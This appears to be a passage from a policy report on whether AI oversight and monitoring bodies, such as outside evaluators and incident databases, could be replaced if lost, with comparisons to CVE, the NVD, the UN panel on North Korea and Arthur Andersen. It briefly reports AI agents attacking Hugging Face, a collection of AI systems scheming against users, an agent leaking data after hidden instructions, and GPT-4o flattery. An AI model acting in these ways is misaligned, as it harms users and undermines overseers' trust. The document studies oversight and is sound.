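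Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. A firm that works with several developers can compare their models and apply lessons from one client's incident to the others. Few organisations have the skill to run advanced cyber tests, so requiring every developer to use a different firm might push some towards weaker evaluators. A more practical safeguard would be to have a second firm repeat a sample of the tests in an environment it had built itself. The second firm could then continue testing if the main one had to stop, although it might need time to expand.

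### When a developer stops the tests

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026. A halt can be prudent, because a test that might harm outsiders should not continue until it is safe. But it leaves little room for a substitute. Another evaluator can replace one that runs out of money, whereas a replacement after a developer's halt needs permission from the company that stopped the evaluations.

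Oversight would continue in a weaker form if either the developer's own staff or an outsider did the testing. If the staff did it, the public would depend on the company's account of itself. An outsider could test products already on sale, but usually with their safeguards on and without access to their inner workings.

The harm from a halt in outside testing depends mainly on what the developer releases in the meantime. If it holds back new models, the testing is only delayed. If it releases one, the public gets a model that outsiders have not checked for dangerous cyber abilities, and testing it later cannot undo what has already happened. A developer could reduce this harm by delaying any release that would normally need external tests whenever those tests are halted.

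Investigations after an incident depend on developers too. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Using two outside organisations is valuable because each can notice what the other overlooks, and readers can compare their conclusions.

The two inquiries were not fully independent of each other. Hugging Face could examine what had reached its own systems, but a full account of what the agents did beforehand required OpenAI's records. If a developer's logs are incomplete, every investigator who relies on them will be missing the same information. A second source of evidence, such as records from the victim or a cloud provider, would help more than a third investigator with the same logs.

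### What embedded evaluators change

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can follow a model during its development and read the full record of an agent's steps, so it is more likely to catch the kind of mistake Kapoor described. At Anthropic, METR can also publish without the company's approval.

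These are large improvements in what an evaluator can see and tell the public, but evaluators still depend on the developer. In November, two months after the pledges, the Associated Press pointed out that AI companies could still limit outside evaluators' access or go without their evaluations.

Adding evaluators protects against METR closing, but not against a developer withdrawing access, which would shut out all of that developer's outside evaluators at once. A request from the White House could be worse than either because it could affect several developers and evaluators at the same time.

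METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI gives it an unusually good basis for comparing them. It also means that if METR lost key staff, or a leak made both companies distrust it, outside scrutiny could weaken at both. Goodfire or Transluce might be able to expand, but each would first have to learn METR's part of the work and earn similar trust.

A pledge may still make removal less likely, because a company that publicly promised an evaluator access will attract attention if it ends that access. This protection is strongest when the evaluator can announce that it has lost access and explain why. It is weaker when the company can narrow access gradually, by delaying documents or leaving the evaluator out of meetings, since no single step looks like a broken promise.

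Requiring notice before an agreement ends can also shorten the gap. Suppose a developer ends all its outside evaluations once every four years on average and takes six months to arrange new ones. Outside evaluation is then available 89% of the time, whether the developer had one evaluator or five, because they all leave together. If the agreements required six months' notice, the parties could arrange replacements while the existing evaluators were still working, and there might be no gap.

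Government testing could be a separate way to evaluate models, but its role has become less clear. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what government testing is for if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government can pay for tests that developers don't want and publish the results without their approval. In 2026 the American center had the staff for at least some of this work, but it was not free to publish and had no legal right to access the models.

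## How far AI incident databases can replace one another

An organization that records incidents looks easier to replace than one that tests unreleased models, because anyone can collect news reports without a developer's permission. Several public databases already do this. But if they all rely on the same newspapers, having several won't help catch incidents those newspapers miss.

### Where the records come from

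The researcher Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because AI, unlike aviation, had no shared record of failures. According to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI helped at first, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database and asks the public for donations. AIID depends on people who send in reports, mostly news articles, and on editors who check them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

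The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically identifies incidents and hazards in news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out AI incidents and *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. An OECD expert group develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

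The table compares these two with four other channels.

| Collection | Source of its records | Who selects or labels them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD AIM | News articles grouped by Event Registry | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies | Public sources and submissions | Human editors | 905 entries in May 2024 |
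| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID | MIT project that relabels AIID's incidents | No incidents of its own |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 channels, including other incident databases | Two human reviewers | 487 records |
| MITRE's reporting form | People who report to MITRE, an American research organisation | MITRE | No public disclosure |

The MIT tracker is useful for analysis but adds no redundancy, since it would receive no new incidents if AIID closed. Other well-known figures also come from AIID. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* takes its numbers from the AI Index, an annual report, which takes them from AIID, so the same rising curve in all three places comes from one source.

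*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as browsers and email. Kumar and colleagues, who all work for the software company Anaconda, searched security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records as well as news and incident databases. This makes the registry partly independent of AIID, but it could not replace AIID because only 184 of its 487 records involve harm that happened. The rest are mostly demonstrations of what could go wrong. The registry also depends on a few sources. In the main group of 336 records that Kumar and colleagues analysed, a single website was the first source for 75, and ten websites accounted for about half.

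AIM and AIID have different methods, suppliers and funders, so AIID could continue without Event Registry, and AIM could continue without AIID's editors. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. If newspapers reported less about AI, both would record fewer incidents, a common-cause failure that neither could make up for. The people involved also overlap. McGregor belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts, and he and two MIT researchers helped write the comparison, so part of the evidence on AIID comes from its founder.

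Social media is a more independent source. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) started from posts about AI systems that appeared to scheme against their users, and identified 895 relevant reports before removing duplicates. Some of these incidents may never have reached a newspaper. However, the collection covers only one kind of behaviour, so it could replace only a small part of AIID or AIM.

### Why two databases count the same event differently

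AIM has about ten times as many entries as AIID, but that doesn't mean it covers ten times as many events. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so articles that appear further apart may become separate entries. A death, a lawsuit a year later and the eventual settlement could count as three incidents in AIM and one in AIID. AIM also includes general stories about a type of harm. AIID sometimes undercounts by putting several closely related events under one title.

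The databases also define incidents differently. AIID includes near harm, AIM lists potential harm separately as hazards, and AIAAIC includes controversies. An event excluded from one database may therefore belong in another, so together they cover more events, but their totals are hard to compare.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. For 2025, they found 77 matching entries in AIM and 12 in AIID. After they removed duplicates and general stories from the AIM results, three individual cases remained. AIID's 12 entries included six individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and general stories. The comparison is rough because they filtered the AIM entries before searching them, but AIM had fewer individual cases despite having many more entries.

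These counts still don't show how well either database could replace the other. If AIM's three cases were all among AIID's six, closing AIM would lose no cases and closing AIID would lose three. If the databases shared no cases, closing AIM would lose three and closing AIID would lose six.

### How overlap measures redundancy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 are in both. Together they hold 300 + 200 − 60 = 440. If A disappeared with its archive, the public would lose its records of 240 incidents, because B has only 60 of A's 300. If B disappeared instead, the public would lose 140. The 60 incidents that would survive the loss of either database are about 14% of the total.

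The sizes of two databases are not enough to calculate how many incidents would be lost with one of them, because some incidents may be in both. In May 2024, AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and AIID 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Losing AIAAIC would have removed 905 incidents from the combined record if the two databases had none in common, and 248 if AIAAIC included every incident in AIID.

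Overlap can also help estimate how many incidents neither database has found. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see how many of a later catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning, which gives

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples and n₁₂ is the number that appear in both. In the example, B contains 60 of A's 300 incidents, or 20%. If B also contains 20% of all incidents, its 200 incidents imply a total of 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. The databases would then be missing 560.

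This works only if the samples are independent and every incident is equally likely to enter a given sample. Databases that rely on the press meet neither condition, because an incident that makes the news can enter both, while one that doesn't will probably enter neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent samples of all incidents, and since the overlap is the denominator, the estimate is too low. If both databases find incidents only through the press, the figure of 1,000 estimates the number of incidents the press covered. If the press covered one incident in four, the true total would be 4,000.

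Unequal coverage has the same effect. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. They suggest that nobody may ever identify the pattern when a credit-scoring model disadvantages people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) presents a model that allows for dependence between lists and for unequal chances of capture. But any such model has to use the listed incidents to infer those missing from every list.

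By contrast, missed matches between records raise the estimate. If an analyst recognised only 45 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimated total would rise to 1,333, and closing A would appear to lose 255 incidents instead of 240. Repeated AIM entries for one event could cause similar errors, so analysts have to remove duplicates before they measure overlap.

### The nearest thing to a measured overlap

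Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues came closest to measuring overlap when they combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They first joined records that cited the same article. Language models then screened AIM's reports for actual harm and judged whether similar records described the same incident. The combined dataset had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872, and AIM added the other 6,129.

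If the figures are taken at face value, about two-thirds of the incidents were only in AIM, so AIID and AIAAIC could not replace its archive. The combined totals aren't enough to judge how well AIM could replace the other two, because they don't include how many of the 2,872 incidents AIM also held.

The figure of 6,129 is probably too high. Allmendinger and colleagues mainly compared records dated within 45 days of each other, and they instructed the language model to keep records separate in unclear cases, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. As a result, AIM's later reports of a known event can be counted as new incidents. To measure redundancy, analysts could take a random sample of AIID's incidents and search AIM for each one by hand, then search AIID for a random sample of AIM's.

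### Old archives and new incidents

AIID offers its complete database for download, so others can keep copies. AIM has no bulk download, and its website exports at most 100 results at a time. Saving all 14,530 entries would take at least 146 exports, so if AIM closed suddenly, the public could lose much of its archive unless somebody had already copied it.

When a report reaches AIID, an editor decides whether it belongs to an existing incident. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) call this step a bottleneck in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from AIID to develop software that ranks the incidents most likely to match a new report. The rankings improved as the software had more past reports to learn from. A successor with a copy of AIID's archive could therefore process new reports faster than one without it, although an editor would still make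 the final decision.

AIAAIC is the closest substitute for AIID's editorial work, since it also accepts reports from anyone and reviews them before publication. If AIID closed, its 123 regular contributors could send their articles to AIAAIC. But AIAAIC would need enough editors to review the extra reports, and it would have to convert AIID's records, because the two databases organise their data differently. AIM needs fewer editors, but it would miss the legal filings and social media posts that AIID's contributors sometimes submit.

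### What only developers and deployers can supply

No public collection can replace the records held by the companies that make and use AI systems. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds of information investigators need. Activity logs show them what an agent received and did, including its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. System documentation and access let them examine how a company trained and set up the agent. Investigators also need information about the tools the agent used.

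If an AI agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger, a newspaper can report the leak and the company's apology. The logs might show that a web page contained hidden instructions, that the company's software failed to filter them out, or that the agent misunderstood an ordinary request. Each cause needs a different remedy, and storing the same newspaper article in ten databases doesn't make it easier to identify the right one.

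Even a developer with full records may struggle to find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company could only suggest that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. An outsider with only examples of flattering answers would have had much less evidence. An investigator with full legal powers still can't recover logs that a company has deleted, so Ezell and colleagues also recommend which records developers and deployers should keep.

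Companies have a strong reason not to share such records, because a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. McGregor wanted companies and governments to contribute to a network of incident collections, but after eight years he concedes that it has not developed as he hoped. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but the knowledge would stay inside the company.

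Companies' financial disclosures don't substitute for incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

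Companies' monitoring misses incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Public reporting channels and company logs therefore supply different information, and neither can fully replace the other.

### Where a rejected reporter could go

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 forms for reporting AI incidents and flaws. Four, one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI, accept only reports about the company's own systems. The table shows the other eight. A *vulnerability* here is a weakness that could threaten security.

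| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | No | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | No | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | Yes | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, previously reported incidents | No | Yes | 10 |
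| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | Yes | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | No | Yes | 10 |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | No | Yes | 29 |

If AIID turned away a nurse who wanted to report that an AI system gave a patient harmful advice, her clearest substitute would be AIAAIC. She could also try MITRE or the OECD, but MITRE would not make her report public. The OECD may be a weaker alternative than its submission form suggests, since its incident monitor, AIM, gets its records from the news and did not allow open submissions when *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) described it.

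The nurse couldn't use any of these three forms anonymously. CERT and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but only about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's form covers only its own systems. Of the 12 forms, only AIID's accepts anonymous reports of harm that don't involve a security weakness, so none of the others could replace it for those reports.

Someone reporting a security flaw has more options, but they serve different purposes. CERT can coordinate a response among several companies and a database can make the flaw known, but only the developer can change its model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when other models could have the same flaw. If one developer ignores a report, other developers may never hear of it unless the person reporting the flaw fills in their forms too.

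Another obstacle is that people may not know where to report. A channel that could in principle replace another is of little use to those who don't know it exists. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted were unaware of existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What common reporting formats would change

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool, to let people write one report and send it to several recipients. It has only six required fields and shows further questions when they are relevant. The user then chooses recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The tool produces the report in a format that other software can read, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

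If AIID closed, someone using the tool could send the same report to another recipient, and might already have done so. Users can also download their reports, which the tool does not store by default, so they would keep their saved copies if the tool itself closed. But a common format can't provide editors to check a report or compel a developer to act on it. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

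Common standards could make it easier to move whole archives between databases. The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), and McGregor credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, two standards bodies. If databases used the same fields and gave each incident a shared identifier, a successor could import old records more easily, and analysts could measure overlap without guessing which records describe the same incident.

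However, sending one report to several databases makes capture-recapture less reliable. Suppose databases A and B from the earlier example both receive the same 100 new reports through a common tool. A now holds 400 incidents, B holds 300, and 160 are in both. The public knows of 540 incidents instead of 440, yet the estimated total falls from 1,000 to 400 × 300 / 160 = 750. If each record showed how it had reached the database, analysts could correct for this by leaving the jointly submitted reports out of the calculation.

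## Monitoring bodies removed in other fields

Computer security has had a shared record of its failures for about 25 years, much longer than AI has. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that the software's maker, a scanning tool and a hospital's IT staff can all identify it the same way. MITRE, the nonprofit behind one of the AI incident forms, runs the programme under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The contract came within hours of lapsing in April 2025.

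### How CVE almost stopped

On 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the CVE programme's board in a leaked letter that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but that no new flaws would be added after 16 April. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) gives an average of 212 new CVEs a day. At that rate, a month's stop would have left more than 6,000 flaws without a CVE number.

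CISA extended the contract by 11 months about 17 hours after the leak, according to CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program*. It could act overnight because the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, according to federal documents cited in The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. A CISA spokesperson confirmed in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) that the agency had used the option. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 16 April confirm that there would be no interruption.

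The cause is still unclear. A week later, a CISA official said the problem was contract administration, not a lack of money. Several people close to the matter told KrebsOnSecurity that the programme's budget had been in doubt until the last minute on earlier occasions. If the contract had lapsed, the reason would have made little difference to anyone who needed a number for a new flaw.

CVE is less redundant than it looks. In February 2026, 506 organisations, mostly software companies, security firms and government bodies, could assign CVE numbers. They all get their authority from MITRE, which also maintains the infrastructure, and none of them alone can replace MITRE.

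Organisations that number flaws also need someone to settle conflicts. At the same meeting on 16 April, the CVE Board discussed an organisation that had assigned new numbers to flaws that already had them. Its supervising body stepped in, and the organisation withdrew the duplicates. Hundreds of organisations could still assign numbers without a central programme, but fewer people could trust that each number referred to a different flaw.

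### The rival schemes

Three alternatives attracted attention within days. Members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to run the programme with money from companies and several governments. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a test version of its European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD). Luxembourg's computer incident centre promoted GCVE, a decentralised system in which independent bodies assign their own numbers.

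These substitutes had been prepared in advance, so they don't show that a new one can be set up in a week. The foundation's organisers had spent a year on their plan, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE Foundation pledges continuity after Mitre funding cut*, and an EU directive of 2022 had told ENISA to build its database. Even so, Pete Allor, an officer of the foundation, expected it to need until December 2025 to start work. If CISA had let the contract lapse, the best-prepared successor might have left a gap of about eight months.

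The foundation planned to take over the whole programme, so it was the most complete substitute and the most contentious. Allor told CyberScoop that dozens of companies and four governments outside the US had pledged support. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, accused some board members of secretly building a rival to the programme they were helping to govern. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because the people who know enough to prepare a replacement often work for the body they would replace.

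GCVE has no central body to lose, but several numbering systems would need lists showing which numbers refer to the same flaw. Linking every pair takes three lists for three systems and ten for five. Ben Edwards, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, predicted "a long period of chaos" if CISA and MITRE left and everyone tried to fill the space. Too many willing substitutes can also delay a handover if nobody has the authority to choose between them.

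### Why the EU database is only a partial substitute

The EU's vulnerability database (EUVD) mostly handles a later step than the CVE programme. First, an authorised organisation gives a flaw a CVE number and publishes a short record. Databases such as the EUVD then import the record and add advice from software makers and national security teams. The EUVD organises known flaws by their CVE numbers, so it depends on the programme it might have to replace.

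Suppose that MITRE stopped running the CVE program and someone then found a flaw in a web server. ENISA could still publish a description and the maker's advice in the EUVD. But a scanning tool that looks for a CVE number would find none, and a hospital that received warnings from two suppliers might not know whether both described the same flaw. The EUVD could replace the catalogue fairly well, but not the shared identifiers that link other organizations' catalogues.

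ENISA has since launched its own system for identifying flaws, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The EU can now name a flaw without MITRE, which makes it a better substitute than it was in April 2025. Software companies outside Europe would still have to adopt the new identifiers and change their tools. Europeans have reportedly begun to discuss whether the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, should refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE numbers. That could give companies a legal reason to switch, although ENISA remains part of the CVE programme and says it is committed to it.

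### CVE in 2026

The March 2026 deadline passed without a crisis. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) recorded that there was no funding cliff and that planning extended well beyond March. Sources told CSO Online that CISA now funded the programme from a protected line in its budget rather than from money left over after other projects.

Outsiders cannot check how strong this protection is. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see its contract with CISA, and a freedom-of-information request went unanswered. The board is largely advisory, so even the people meant to guide the programme don't know when the contract expires or how CISA could end it.

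The rescue also made a substitute less urgent. By March 2026 the CVE Foundation was reconsidering its role, and Allor asked why he should wrestle a horse to the ground when he could use it bridled. He still attended board meetings in August, according to the CVE Board's minutes (2026). Some private preparations are more likely to last. For example, the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the system faltered. But reserved numbers run out, and at 212 flaws a day, a block of 1,000 would cover the whole programme for less than five days.

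In June, DiMolfetta reported that an amendment planned for the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make it harder to lose the programme through neglect, but if CISA remained the only funder, the law would also fix the concentrated design in place.

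In September CISA promised to lead and sustain the programme "into the foreseeable future" and published a plan for better records (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), which covered the plan, still reported uncertainty about long-term funding. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 told IT Pro that the system ran "uncomfortably close to a single point of failure". Both accounts can be true, because funding that is safe this year still depends on next year's budget.

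### A slow loss at the National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lost much of its function without any such crisis. A CVE record often contains little more than a description. NIST's analysts add a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of weakness and the affected products, and security teams use this information to decide what to fix first.

In early 2024 NIST began to fall behind in labelling software flaws. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, attribute this to the growing number of flaws, while Akhoundali and colleagues also mention a lack of funding. Jerry Gamblin, a specialist on CVE, told CyberScoop that a contract had expired and that nobody had given a good explanation. NIST responded in 2025 by ceasing to label flaws from before 2018. From 15 April 2026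 it limited its work to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that is on a list of critical software.

Akhoundali and colleagues found that by February 2026, 94,568 of the database's 332,207 entries were marked "deferred" and another 28,394 were awaiting analysis. The website was still online and NIST still employed analysts, so nobody had to find a substitute by a particular date, whereas CVE had a deadline that alarmed the industry.

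The substitutes are partial. In 2024, CISA began adding its own information to CVE records, including whether attackers are using a flaw. But CISA also pays for CVE, so a cut to its budget could damage both the numbering of flaws and this replacement for NIST's labels. VulnCheck publishes a longer list of exploited flaws than CISA does, but its users depend on one private company whose sources they cannot fully inspect.

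Dixit and colleagues tested whether software could supply the missing labels. They trained a small language model on NIST's labels for flaws from 2022 and 2023, then gave it the descriptions of 36,325 flaws from 2024. It assigned the same severity level as NIST to 69.9% of them. It also rated as critical 77% of the flaws that NIST rated critical, but fewer than half of its "critical" labels matched NIST's.

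A simpler statistical method that counted words agreed with NIST on 67.1% of flaws. If the two methods' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 10%. They were both wrong on 24%, the same kind of overlap that experiments have found between AI judges.

The language model can partly substitute for NIST's labeling because NIST left a large public archive to learn from. That archive becomes less useful as new kinds of flaw appear. The model named the correct type of weakness for only 7% of 3,023 flaws with less common types. NIST's labels are imperfect too, since trained analysts sometimes disagree, but without new human labels, errors by either the model or the analysts become harder to correct.

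### A review board dismissed during an inquiry

The US Cyber Safety Review Board ended much more abruptly. The Department of Homeland Security had set up the board of government officials and private experts in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email accounts and criticised the company's security culture.

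On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had just begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Later that year, Democratic senators asked the department to revive the board.

Some related work continued, and in August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published joint technical advice on the hackers' methods. The advice helped network operators look for intruders, but it did not replace an inquiry into why the companies had been vulnerable and what the government had missed.

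The board's earlier reports were still public, and its former members still had the knowledge and skills for such an inquiry. The board had lacked the power to compel companies to give evidence, but its members lost their official reason to ask for records and a place to publish joint findings. A private group of the same experts could have written about Salt Typhoon, but telephone companies would have had less reason to answer its questions.

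### Sanctions monitoring without the United Nations

From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated violations of sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while 13 of the council's 15 members voted to renew it and China abstained. Russia had an interest in the findings because the panel had been examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. The mandate ended on 30 April.

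The sanctions themselves remained in force. In October 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. The gap was about five and a half months up to the announcement, or 13 months up to the first report. The longer figure is more useful because a monitor that has not reported does not yet perform the function.

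The new team could use the panel's public reports and similar methods, and its governments could add their own intelligence, but it could not inherit the UN mandate. Security Council resolutions had urged every country to cooperate with the panel, including countries that disliked its conclusions. The new team speaks for 11 governments that are all friendly to the United States, so Russia and China can reject its reports as one side's accusations. It has less authority than the panel had, but it is harder for Russia to remove because Russia cannot veto it.

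### A disaster database moves to a nonprofit

The most complete transfer happened in climate data. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of American weather disasters since 1980 that had each caused at least $1 billion in damage. In May 2025 it announced that it would stop updating the database but keep the existing records available.

Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the work at NOAA, and restarted the disaster database in October 2025. It used the same approach and added 14 disasters from the first half of 2025, which caused about $101 billion in damage. Publication had stopped for roughly five months, but the record has no gap because researchers could still estimate in October the damage from a January fire.

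This kind of recovery is impossible for some oversight functions, such as testing AI models before their release. Climate Central could continue the disaster database without the power to inspect anyone, because the database combined public figures with insurance data. It needed an experienced scientist, donors and access to those sources. The database is no longer an official federal record, and it now depends on a nonprofit's fundraising.

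### Arthur Andersen and the other auditors

In financial auditing, by contrast, legal authority passed to substitutes almost immediately. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and shredded documents as Enron collapsed. US prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed American companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to restore the firm.

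Most of Andersen's listed clients moved to the other four large firms. In some places whole teams of Andersen auditors moved too, so the people who knew a company's accounts could keep auditing them at a new firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission eased the handover with temporary rules that let affected companies file unaudited accounts first and audited ones later.

Clients replaced their auditor quickly because the law required each listed company to have one, and because other firms already had the licences, staff and methods to do the work. Hadfield and Clark's proposal for competing AI regulators relies on the same mechanism. Outside evaluation of AI is less protected today, because a developer that loses an evaluator can often carry on without a replacement.

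Andersen's clients found other auditors, but the handover left the system with less redundancy and made it harder to remove the next bad auditor. In 2003, the US General Accounting Office found that the remaining four firms audited companies responsible for 99% of all sales by listed American companies. When prosecutors investigated one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled without taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought fear of leaving only three large auditors had influenced the decision.

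### What moved and what did not

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | What stopped | Gap | Who took over | What carried over | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE, 2025 | Nothing, though new entries nearly did | None | Nobody, because MITRE continued | Everything | Confidence in a single funder |
| National Vulnerability Database, from 2024 | Timely labels, later labels for most new flaws | Continuing for much of the work | CISA, VulnCheck and others, in part | Old labels and public scoring rules | Consistent labels from one official source |
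| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2025 | Inquiry into Salt Typhoon | No successor that year | Security agencies, for technical advice only | Published reports and members' skills | An official inquiry with outside experts |
| UN panel on North Korea, 2024 | UN sanctions reports | 13 months | A team from 11 countries | Published evidence and methods | UN mandate and claim on all members |
| Billion-dollar disaster database, 2025 | Updates | About 5 months | Climate Central | Archive, method and lead scientist | Federal status |
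| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Audits by one of five large firms | Short for most clients | Mainly the other four | Clients, many staff and standard methods | A fifth large competitor |

If data and methods move more easily than legal authority and access, successors should usually have the old records and techniques but lack the old powers. The UN panel fits this prediction best, because its successor could copy almost everything except the mandate. The Cyber Safety Review Board fits too, because its knowledge remained after its official position ended. The National Vulnerability Database fits only in part. Its archive and scoring rules remained available, but it mainly lacked analysts' time, which is neither data nor legal power.

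The other cases are less helpful. CVE never stopped, so it did not test whether its work could move elsewhere. The disaster database moved easily, but it had no power over anyone that could be lost in the move. Arthur Andersen contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis because its successors could sign audits at once, although they already had this authority and did not inherit it from Andersen.

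Authority therefore seems to transfer slowly when only one body holds it and quickly when several bodies already do. For example, CISA and VulnCheck both keep lists of exploited vulnerabilities. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 1,513 vulnerabilities on CISA's list and 4,599 on VulnCheck's, which includes CISA's. US civilian agencies must fix those on CISA's list by a deadline, but VulnCheck can only advise them. If CISA stopped, VulnCheck would have more than enough data to continue the list but couldn't require agencies to act on it.

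An AI testing institute resembles the UN panel more than the disaster database, because others can copy its published tests more easily than they can gain its access to unreleased models. Data can be just as hard to transfer when nobody else has a copy, as with the AI incident monitor that doesn't allow bulk downloads. Skilled staff may also take other jobs during a long gap in operations.

### The cases that nobody rescued

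These six cases probably make rescue look more common than it is. CVE and the disaster database had many users who complained loudly, and journalists covered the threat and the recovery. A small monitoring office that closes and isn't replaced may get one short news item or none.

Suppose governments close 50 monitoring bodies and ten find successors. If journalists write about eight of those ten but only four of the other 40, anyone who relies on news reports will find 12 cases and conclude that two-thirds of closed bodies find a successor, when the true share is one-fifth.

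A researcher who counts successors on the day they are announced will also overestimate how many functions survive. The CVE Foundation and the sanctions team both attracted attention when they were founded, but only the sanctions team went on to do the removed body's work.

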